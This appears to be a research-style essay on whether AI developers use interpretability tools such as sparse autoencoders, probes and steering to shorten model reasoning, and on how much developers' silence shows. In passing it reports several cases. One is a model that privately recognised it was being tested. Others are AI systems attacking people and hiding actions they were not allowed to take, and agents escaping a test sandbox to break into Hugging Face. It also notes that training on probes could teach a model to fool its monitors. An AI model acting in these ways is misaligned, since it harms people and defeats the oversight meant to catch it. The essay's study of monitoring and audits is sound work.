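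The table shows the percentage of responses with an unexpected switch to each language, after training on 210,000 examples:

| Model | Training | Chinese | Russian | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Fine-tuning | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Fine-tuning, then RL | 0.66 | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Fine-tuning with a penalty | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Fine-tuning with SAE features | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
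| Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuning | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuning, then RL | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuning with a penalty | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuning with SAE features | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

After training with the features, the smaller model switched to Chinese in 0.22% of responses, compared with 0.53% for the penalty, the best alternative. For the larger model, the advantage was only four responses in 10,000. *SASFT* reports that the method more than halved switching in 23 of 30 cases, across five models, three languages and two sizes of training set. Both papers say that it consistently outperforms RL, but there is at least one exception. With 110,000 examples, Qwen3-8B switched to Russian in 0.06% of responses after RL and in 0.07% after training with features.

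The team couldn't use this method against repetition because the repetition features also activate when repetition is harmless, such as when a user asks the model to repeat a question or when the model copies out the options in a multiple-choice test. Suppressing these features could have damaged the model's ability to do such tasks.

### Choosing safety examples by their features

In the third training experiment, Alibaba used features to choose data. The team looked for safety-related features that the existing training examples rarely or never activated, had another language model write requests meant to activate them, and kept only those that did. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 4,000 real safety examples and 4,000 synthetic ones. Its safety score was 77.75, compared with 72.00 when the synthetic examples were chosen without features and 78.75 with 120,000 real examples.

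The score gives equal weight to answering harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Choosing examples by features improved the score by making the model more helpful. Wrongful refusals fell from 36% to 20.5%, while the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose from 20% to 24%.

Alibaba Cloud advertises about 15 times better data efficiency, a figure that probably comes from matching the results of 120,000 examples with 8,000. As with Kimi K2, this efficiency concerns training data, not the length of answers.

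### How close this comes to token efficiency

Preventing endless repetition saves tokens. If a normal response takes 5,000 tokens, a loop runs to a limit of 32,000, and 1% of responses loop, the average is 5,270 tokens, and eliminating loops would lower it by about 5%. The other 99% of responses would be no shorter, whereas Moonshot's Toggle shortened successful chains of thought. A user can also limit the length of a loop in the chain of thought by setting Qwen3's thinking budget. *Qwen-Scope* reports no token counts for its RL experiment, so the actual saving is unknown.

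Steered rollouts are useful against loops because loops are rare. A developer could try the same design on overthinking, by finding features linked to needless checking, steering one rollout in each group toward more of it, and penalizing the result with RL, but long responses are already common. An ordinary group often contains one correct response of 3,000 tokens and another of 9,000, so a length penalty can work without steering.

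The approach to language mixing looks more promising for this purpose because it acts on individual tokens. If a model has a "needless checking" feature, an extra training term tied to it could single out the unnecessary steps, unlike a length penalty. But such a feature may not exist. The team had expected harmful and harmless repetition to have separate features and found that they shared them. A feature for checking might likewise respond to both useful and needless checks.

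The team's failure to steer toward good rollouts is also relevant, because short, correct chains of thought are a kind of good rollout. But it isn't decisive, since the academic method S3-CoT produced training examples by steering a model toward shorter reasoning.

Alibaba had not yet applied its tools to long reasoning when it released them. *Qwen-Scope* lists reasoning models as a direction for future work and suggests studying which steps in a chain of thought matter causally. It warns that analyzing a single pass through the network may not be enough for models that reason over many steps.

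### Whether Alibaba trained a released model this way

Neither the training sections of *Qwen-Scope* nor Alibaba Cloud's announcement names a released model that Alibaba trained with these methods. The RL experiment starts from models that the team fine-tuned for the purpose, and the other two experiments adapt Qwen models that were already public. In the announcement, Alibaba Cloud writes that interpretability can be "one of the core engines driving model evolution", which is a claim about its potential.

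Alibaba could have used the methods in a product without mentioning it. It had the technique for reducing language mixing by July 2025, well before Qwen-Scope, and the Qwen3.5 model card discloses almost nothing about training. Alibaba also had a commercial reason to fix the problem, because customers notice unexpected Chinese in an English answer. But no document described here shows that it used SAEs to do so.

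The experiments are still an example of interpretability research leading directly to a better-behaved product, though the gains are modest and the models small. Researchers developed SAEs for language models largely to understand them. *Qwen-Scope* cites Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, who used SAEs to interpret a small language model in 2023, and adopts a training technique from Gao and colleagues at OpenAI that keeps features from going permanently inactive. Alibaba then used the resulting tools to make models write better text.

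DeepSeek and Moonshot could benefit from such research without doing it themselves. Both publish their models' weights, so outsiders can study the activations, as Boppana and colleagues did with DeepSeek-R1 and Zhang and colleagues did with Moonshot's Kimi-VL. The internal measurements in the companies' own technical reports, such as capped attention scores and clamped outliers, concern training stability.

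### Audits before release

Anthropic reports using interpretability to check models before it releases them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) describes a tool made of two language models. One translates an activation into ordinary sentences, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from those sentences alone. RL rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the sentences have to carry information about the activation.

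Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, explains that earlier tools such as sparse autoencoders (SAEs) still produce complex output. Natural language autoencoders produce sentences, which are easier to read but not necessarily true. The training doesn't directly reward explanations for being faithful or even understandable, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

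Anthropic used the tool in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in normal use, and a monitor that reads only the chain of thought would miss the difference. In a separate benchmark, AI agents equipped with the tool did better than the baselines at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned.

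Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, cites Anthropic's study of test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as one of the cases that shaped his views on how to do interpretability.

Anthropic presents this as an auditing tool. A tool of this kind might also show when a model has settled on an answer, which would help diagnose overthinking.

### Monitors and investigations

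On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had changed its priorities. Its main aim had been to explain neural networks fully by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. It now focuses on work that it expects to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

One reason for the change is that reading a model's output may catch fewer problems as models do more of their thinking internally. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and writes that this concern makes it more urgent to improve and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly.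 Shorter written reasoning is thus increasing the demand for interpretability at two companies, whether or not interpretability helped to shorten it.

The other reason is that there are more and more incidents to explain. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people and computer systems, and have tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted and what in its situation influenced the decision. Anthropic's team has worked on several of these cases, including one from a test by the UK AI Security Institute.

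Of Lindsey's stated aims, the closest to ordinary model training is to anticipate how training will affect a model's alignment. This work could teach Anthropic how training shapes behavior in general, including how long a model reasons, but its stated purpose is safety.

OpenAI mentioned activation monitoring in the September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra as a possible addition to reading the chain of thought. By October 29, it was using activation probes as the first layer of its internal monitoring system, according to *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). In the later layers, a model reviews suspicious activity, an agent looks into it, and a further automated investigation follows. People respond to the findings. Probes suit the first layer because they can check a large amount of traffic with little compute.

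OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists three ways the company assesses alignment: monitoring, fixed tests, and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behavior.

OpenAI also has experience of steering models with features. In 2025, its researchers were studying why narrow training can make a model misbehave broadly when they found features that correspond to different "personas", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI found features in AI models that correspond to different ‘personas’*. One researcher said that OpenAI could steer such a feature to make the model more aligned. The same technique could plausibly control how wordy a model is, so OpenAI has had the relevant skills since at least 2025.

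However, interpretability is not yet a routine part of OpenAI's investigations. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, searched the 91-page report on the incident by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and did not find the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic". OpenAI's own 51-page report didn't contain them either. Both reports deal with safety, where OpenAI would have had little reason to hide such work.

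Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed direction a year before Anthropic's announcement. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a move away from reverse-engineering whole networks and toward problems that bear directly on whether advanced AI goes well. The team chooses problems where its skills give it an advantage and measures progress by experiment. This emphasis on measurable results could make its methods more useful to the people who train Gemini, but the team's stated goal is safety.

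### Two readings of the record

One explanation for this pattern is that developers publish uses of interpretability in training when they have them. Alibaba reported using it against repetition and language mixing, and also described a failed attempt. It would have had good reason to report token savings too, because they are a selling point. Alibaba probably had no such savings to report in April 2026, especially since it listed the study of long reasoning as future work.

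Developers may also publish mainly the uses that suit a research or safety release. *Qwen-Scope* accompanies a set of free research tools, and its experiments show other researchers how to use them. The accounts from Anthropic and Google DeepMind come from interpretability teams with safety goals, and OpenAI's posts are about detecting and measuring misalignment. A team that used probes to train a commercial model to reason more briefly would be unlikely to announce it in any of these places.

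OpenAI's interest in outside expertise fits both explanations. In November 2026, The Information reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* that OpenAI had discussed acquiring or working with Goodfire, the company that used probes as a reward in RL. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that people can understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters without first separating them into features with an SAE. If he is right, interpretability would take less work for both safety and capability teams.

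The published experiments make it somewhat less likely that Alibaba was using interpretability to shorten reasoning without disclosing it, at least up to April 2026. They barely change that likelihood for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. OpenAI says that it trained Astra to use fewer tokens but doesn't name any method, whether length penalties or probes.

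## What silence about interpretability can and cannot show

DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all described their models without crediting interpretability for shorter reasoning. That silence is evidence against its use only to the extent that a developer who had used it would have said so. DeepSeek published the formula for V4.1-Flash's length penalty, so it would probably have mentioned a reward based on the model's activations. Anthropic didn't explain Claude Fable 5's token savings, so its announcement would probably have been the same even if interpretability had helped.

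### The rule and its arithmetic

The astronomer Carl Sagan called it a fallacy to conclude that a claim must be false because nobody has proved it true. The philosopher Christopher Stephens agrees, but he also examines cases in which evidence only makes a claim more or less probable. In those cases, silence can lower a claim's probability without reducing it to zero, and Bayes' theorem gives the size of the change.

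Let *p* be the probability, before anyone reads the report, that a developer used interpretability to shorten reasoning. Let *m* be the probability that a developer who had done so would mention it in the report. If no developer claims a use that didn't happen, then:

probability of use after silence = *p*(1 − *m*) / [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)]

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 developers, 100 used interpretability this way. If 60% of those users would mention it, 40 stay silent, along with the 900 developers who had nothing to mention. Users then make up 40 of the 940 silent developers, or about 4%. If only 5% of users would mention it, they make up 95 of the 995 silent developers, or about 9.5%, barely below the original 10%.

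These figures are illustrative, as are the others in this table:

| Chance that a user would mention it | Chance of use after silence, starting from 10% | Chance of use after silence, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% | 48.7% |
| 30% | 7.2% | 41.2% |
| 60% | 4.3% | 28.6% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 9.1% |

How likely it is that a silent developer uses interpretability to reduce token use depends heavily on the starting probability. Two people who agree that a developer using it would mention it 60% of the time can still reach final estimates of 4% and 29% if they start from different probabilities. A low starting probability is reasonable for a developer that already trains with RL, because black-box rewards can produce savings as large as most developers advertise. A higher one is reasonable for a company with a large interpretability team.

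### When several documents are silent

Suppose a developer publishes three documents and none of them mentions interpretability. Suppose also that a developer that uses interpretability would mention it in each document 60% of the time. If the three chances are independent, such a developer would leave it out of all three only 6.4% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4), and the probability of use falls from 10% to about 0.7%. But if a single decision settled the content of all three, such as a company rule against discussing training methods, the two extra documents add no evidence, and the probability falls only to about 4%, as it would with one document.

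Even a modest chance that a company forbids any mention of interpretability removes most of the benefit of checking extra documents. Suppose that chance is 30%, and that otherwise each document from a company that uses interpretability has an 86% chance of mentioning it. Each document still has about a 60% chance of mentioning it overall, but all three would omit it about 30% of the time. Finding no mention in all three therefore lowers the probability of use only to 3.2%.

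OpenAI's documents probably all omit interpretability for the same reason. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about the results. A company that reviews an outsider's text this closely is likely to review its own too. The omission from the GPT-6 Astra launch announcement, the post for business customers and the system card should therefore count as little more evidence than an omission from one document.

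Silence from different developers can't be combined in this way, because each developer's silence is evidence mainly about its own models. Moonshot's account of Toggle provides almost no information about how Google trained Gemini. Adding more developers also makes it more likely that at least one used interpretability without reporting it. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each had an independent 9.5% chance of having used interpretability to shorten reasoning, the chance that at least one did would be 26%.

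### What developers usually include

A developer mentions a method only if it describes the relevant stage of training, gives enough detail for the method to appear, and doesn't deliberately leave it out. To use invented figures, the chances of a detailed technical report meeting these three conditions might be 90%, 85% and 80%, which multiply to about 61%. For a launch announcement, they might be 30%, 30% and 50%, which multiply to 4.5%. The two disclosure rates in the first example could arise this way.

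The level of detail varies even within one company. DeepSeek named the method behind V3.1's shorter reasoning but didn't explain it, described V4's length penalties without a formula, and published the formula for V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek's silence about interpretability is therefore much better evidence that it wasn't used for V4.1-Flash than that it wasn't used for V3.1.

OpenAI's silence about interpretability doesn't show that it didn't use interpretability to shorten Astra's reasoning. OpenAI says it trained Astra to complete tasks in fewer tokens, so it must have used some method, but its accounts of Astra don't name one. They don't mention length penalties, token budgets or distillation either, yet few people would conclude that OpenAI used none of these. OpenAI left out whatever method it did use, which suggests that it would have left out interpretability too.

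### Secrecy and fear of copying

Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publicly share commercially sensitive material, such as compute and training information.

Anthropic acted on this policy when METR assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions. The company said it was protecting confidential information that competitors could use to speed up their own work. When a committee of the British Parliament asked for the full report, White refused on the company's behalf in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify.

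METR's assessment wasn't about interpretability, and nothing in its public text suggests that the redacted parts were. The redactions matter here because a new way to save tokens is the kind of information Anthropic says it removes. A method that lets a company serve the same customers with a third less computation is most valuable while competitors don't have it, and a reward formula is easy to copy.

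Published and private versions of the same document can also differ. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. Anthropic considered its estimate more likely too high than too low, so the public statement matched its best guess but left out much of its uncertainty. A company that simplifies its account of a subject it regards as a major risk could easily leave a training technique out of a product announcement.

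Moonshot and DeepSeek have published their reward formulas. They also release their models' weights, so they have less to protect than Anthropic and may gain more from a reputation for good research. Their silence about interpretability is therefore more informative than Anthropic's.

### Reputation

A company's reputation could give it reasons to advertise its use of interpretability or to hide it. *The Epistemic Weight of Silence* offers a way to tell which applies. Silence, it argues, often reflects a conflict between what a source wants its audience to believe and limits on what it can say, such as the need to be accurate. If a company wants people to believe that interpretability improves its products but has to be truthful, its silence suggests that it has no such improvement to report. This inference doesn't hold if the company is silent because it wants to keep its methods secret.

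Some organizations clearly want to advertise such uses. In September 2026, the research institute Ai2 published an article on how the interpretability company Goodfire used Ai2's open training tools. Goodfire predicted how training would change a model's behavior, traced unwanted behavior to individual training examples, and tested fixes that kept the gains in capability. Both organizations benefit from the publicity, since Ai2 wants people to use its tools and Goodfire sells its methods. Alibaba likewise publicized its training experiments when it released Qwen-Scope.

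OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind present interpretability mainly as safety work, so they would risk more damage to their reputations if they used it to make models cheaper to run. Critics could say that their safety research was speeding up the race to build more capable AI.

Training on a probe's output may also teach the model to satisfy the probe without changing the behavior it is supposed to detect, which might make similar probes less reliable as monitors. OpenAI uses activation probes in its internal monitoring, so if it admitted to training on them, outsiders could reasonably ask whether the monitors still worked. That gives OpenAI a reason to hide the method, but also a reason to avoid it, which lowers the starting probability that OpenAI uses it.

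### The transparency index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures developers' disclosure more broadly, scoring each company on 100 indicators. Its third edition added indicators on subjects such as how developers acquire data (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). It covers 13 companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba for the first time (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

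FoxxeLabs' *Stanford AI Index 2026* (2026) reports that the average transparency score fell from 58 to 40. It dates the lower score to 2026, but that score comes from the transparency index's December 2025 edition. FoxxeLabs lists dataset sizes, parameter counts and computing costs among the details that leading developers increasingly withhold. But the transparency index's team also made several indicators harder to satisfy and changed which companies it scored, so greater secrecy doesn't account for all of the 18-point drop.

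The developers that cooperated with the index are not always the most open about reasoning length. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) records that Google and OpenAI submitted reports on their own models, while the index's team had to prepare those for Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba. DeepSeek has since published a complete length penalty, but Google and OpenAI have not. The scores also cover older models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3. The index supports a low estimate of how much developers disclose in general, but it can't show how likely a particular company would be to mention interpretability.

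### What the law requires

Current laws do little to make silence about training methods more informative. California and the European Union have passed laws requiring transparency about the risks of frontier AI, according to an article by the index's team, reposted by Writing Partners (2026). But a company can describe those risks in full without explaining how it shortened a model's reasoning.

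The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document their training techniques and the reasons for their main design choices, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers must give this documentation to regulators on request but don't have to publish it. The EU's voluntary code of practice supplies a standard form for the documentation and encourages companies to consider publishing what they enter. California's law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments, but lets them remove trade secrets.

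Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) describes the same trend more widely, with voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly focused on non-public disclosure. European regulators could therefore obtain a record of interpretability's role in a model's training that the public never sees.

### How visible each kind of use would be

Some uses of interpretability are much easier to omit from a report than others. For each use, the next table gives an illustrative chance that a developer who had used interpretability this way would mention it. It also gives the probability that a developer used it if the report doesn't mention it, starting from a probability of 10%.

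| Use of interpretability | Detailed recipe: chance of a mention | Probability after silence | Launch announcement: chance of a mention | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering or stopping the model during use | 90% | 1.1% | 5% | 9.5% |
| Reward computed from activations | 80% | 2.2% | 5% | 9.5% |
| Diagnosis of wasted reasoning | 30% | 7.2% | 2% | 9.8% |
| Idea for a reward that needs only the text | 10% | 9.1% | 1% | 9.9% |

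Steering would be hardest to hide in a model with published weights. If DeepSeek's savings depended on a probe that stops the model early, anyone running the weights would need the probe to get the same savings. OpenAI could run such a probe on its own servers, and customers would notice only shorter responses.

A reward computed from activations would be a major part of a training recipe, because the developer would have to train the probes, run them on every rollout and make sure the model wasn't learning to fool them. Moonshot and DeepSeek state what their length rewards contain. A complete formula is direct evidence about that part of the training, so it doesn't depend on an argument from silence.

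The formula doesn't cover where the training examples came from. A developer could steer a model to write short chains of thought, as S3-CoT does, and fine-tune on them. Its report might call them only "concise responses." The steering is easier to leave out than a reward, though a thorough account of the training data would include it.

Interpretability research might influence a training method without leaving any record, even inside the company. An engineer who proposes a penalty on tokens after the first correct answer might cite only the cost of long responses, and might have forgotten the paper on probes that gave them the idea months earlier. We can therefore infer very little about this kind of influence from a report's silence, however detailed the report is.

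### The case for little spillover

One argument for reading the silence as evidence of little spillover is that the two developers that explain their methods most fully, Moonshot and DeepSeek, shortened reasoning with rewards that don't require information about the model's internals. DeepSeek's published argument for its formula doesn't use internals either. Independent experiments with similar rewards saved comparable numbers of tokens, so these reports contain no large unexplained saving that interpretability might account for.

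Incentives also support this reading. Lower token use is a selling point and interpretability teams have to justify their budgets, so a team that had cut the cost of running a popular model would want its colleagues, and probably the public, to know. Since Alibaba published even modest results from small models, it would be surprising if every developer with a larger success had kept quiet.

One objection is that the best evidence comes from the developers least likely to have used interpretability. Moonshot and DeepSeek disclose the most about reasoning length, but neither is known for interpretability research. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest interpretability teams and disclose the least. Suppose there is a 5% chance that DeepSeek used interpretability to shorten reasoning and a 20% chance that Anthropic did. Suppose also that, if they had used it, DeepSeek would have a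 60% chance of mentioning it and Anthropic a 5% chance. If neither mentions it, the probability falls to about 2% for DeepSeek but only to about 19% for Anthropic.

The argument from incentives is also weaker for commercial models than for research releases like Alibaba's. A team that improved a flagship product might get credit inside the company, and keeping the result there would protect it from competitors.

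### The case for hidden spillover

The opposing case relies mainly on what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't disclose. None of them explains any method it used to shorten reasoning, Anthropic has redacted information specifically to avoid helping competitors, and all three employ people who know how to read and steer activations. In published experiments, probes and steering save about as many tokens as length penalties do. OpenAI's savings with Astra are also larger than a length penalty alone has achieved on a strong model, which leaves some of them unexplained.

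These points show that interpretability could have contributed to Astra's lower token use without anyone outside the company knowing, but not that it did. If a developer would almost never mention a method it used, its silence barely changes the probability that it used that method. Secrecy is no reason to raise the probability, because it could also hide better training data, a larger network or a new kind of length penalty, any of which could explain the lower token use. Anyone who thinks the probability is well above 10% needs other evidence, such as a statement from an engineer or a job description that mentions the work.

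The strongest part of this case is that interpretability may have given developers ideas, because even an open developer might not report that influence. But interpretability is also easiest to replace as a source of ideas, since Zhai and colleagues diagnosed wasted reasoning from outputs alone. Even if an engineer got an idea from a probe, a colleague might soon have had the same idea without one.

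### A confirmed use would not settle the question

Even if OpenAI announced that it had used probes to shorten Astra's reasoning, the size of the spillover from interpretability would still be unknown. The probes would have added nothing if a well-tuned length penalty could have saved as many tokens at the same accuracy and cost.

If interpretability had a one-in-four chance of beating the best black-box method where a developer used it, a 4.3% chance of use would imply about a 1% chance of spillover through that use, and a 9.5% chance would imply about 2.4%. The one-in-four figure is invented, and nobody has run the experiment that would measure it. Alibaba's test against repetition also lacked a black-box comparison.

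Interpretability can also help a company find an improvement sooner. Suppose a probe leads a company to a reward that cuts its token use by 20%, and a competitor would have found the same reward six months later by reading chains of thought. Interpretability then contributed six months of that saving, because both companies would have had the reward after that anyway. A technical report would rarely contain enough history to estimate the delay.

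Spillover can also occur when the developer never uses interpretability itself. Boppana and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's activations often reveal its answer to an easy recall question from the first step. An engineer at another company could read this, conclude that easy questions need less reasoning, and reduce the token budget for them. The company's report could then be complete and honest without mentioning interpretability. Citations would help trace this influence, but engineers don't cite every paper that shaped their thinking, and a launch announcement may have no references.

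### Other places to look

Technical reports are not the only records that could reveal a use of interpretability in training.

| Record | What it could reveal | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Patent applications | A method, in enough detail for a specialist to reproduce it | They usually become public 18 months after filing. They don't show whether the company used the method, and a company can choose secrecy instead |
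| Job notices | A team that applies interpretability to RL or to the cost of running models | They show what a company plans to do, not what worked |
| Staff talks, interviews and papers | Where an idea came from, including ideas that left no written record | Confidentiality agreements, imperfect memory, and a wish to claim credit |
| Court filings | Internal messages and testimony | They cover only what the dispute is about, and courts can seal trade secrets |
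| Securities filings | Major costs, risks and acquisitions | They rarely describe individual training methods |

The delay in publishing patent applications matters because many of these models are new. An application filed in June 2026 would normally become public in December 2027, so the absence of a patent today is very weak evidence about Astra or Fable 5.1. Staff accounts could be the most useful record of the influence of ideas, since only they are likely to show what an engineer had been reading.

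Press reports revealed OpenAI's interest in buying Goodfire, an interpretability startup, which OpenAI's technical documents did not. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Sam Altman and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a report that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable without the deal. The price shows that OpenAI valued interpretability highly, but the timing suggests that its reason was safety and security.

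Legislators can also ask companies for documents. After Anthropic refused to provide METR's full report, the committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), asked the same day for a confidential copy by December 11. If Anthropic agrees, members of Parliament will see evidence that the public can't. The report is about how much AI speeds up research, so it may contain nothing on the length of reasoning.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

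Since the second half of 2026, outside assessors have worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI with much more access than earlier evaluators had. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot from those months in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read the raw chains of thought. That access is enough to measure how long a model reasons but not to find out how the developer trained it.

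The newer arrangements reach further into training:

| Assessor | What it can examine | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, plus about 15 interviews | Its conclusions, with redactions by Anthropic. It can say when redactions affected a finding |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Training checkpoints, relevant training data, records of changes made during training, and discussions with researchers | Two reports. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
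| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, rollouts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest RL run | Its findings, subject to redactions and delays |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internals of models, including during training | Findings as the work progresses, though its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, raw chains of thought, alignment tests and transcripts | Results on released models only, with possible redactions of intellectual property |

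METR's team at Anthropic had the broadest access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company gave six people equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says they did the work of about two and a half full-time employees over eleven weeks. They could have come across a reward based on probes, but they were measuring the pace of research, so they had little reason to look for one or to mention it.

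METR also read a private version of Anthropic's August risk report, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR was allowed to disclose this disagreement, which shows that an assessor can correct a company's public account even when the assessor can't publish all the evidence. An assessor could make a similar correction about interpretability only if its task included that subject.

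Apollo Research is better placed to find such a use at OpenAI. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months there, studying whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' control and whether people could detect the reasoning behind it. Both questions give Apollo a reason to examine how OpenAI shortened Astra's chain of thought, because a length penalty can remove text that monitors need, and a reward based on probes could train a model to evade the probes.

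The terms limit what Apollo could say about its findings. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's statement that it can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that a probe had inspired a penalty, and nothing in writing supported the claim, OpenAI could keep the claim out of the report by refusing to confirm it. Apollo could still disclose that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and explain how that limited its own conclusions.

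Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes narrower access. For six weeks starting in early December, its staff will study OpenAI's alignment tests, not its training rewards. Transluce writes that this isn't comparable to the "employee-level" access Altman had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the whole program falls far short of that promise. Transluce will publish which requests for further access OpenAI approved or declined, and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete findings.

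Goodfire differs from the others because its work could become a case of spillover. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists it as an assessor, and the terms Mowshowitz quotes include monitoring and debugging training runs. OpenAI's researchers are to use the results for safety improvements, but someone who looks inside a model to learn why a training run went wrong could also notice that the model keeps reasoning after it has settled on an answer. The agreement therefore makes it more likely that interpretability will influence OpenAI's future models. It has little bearing on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released two months earlier.
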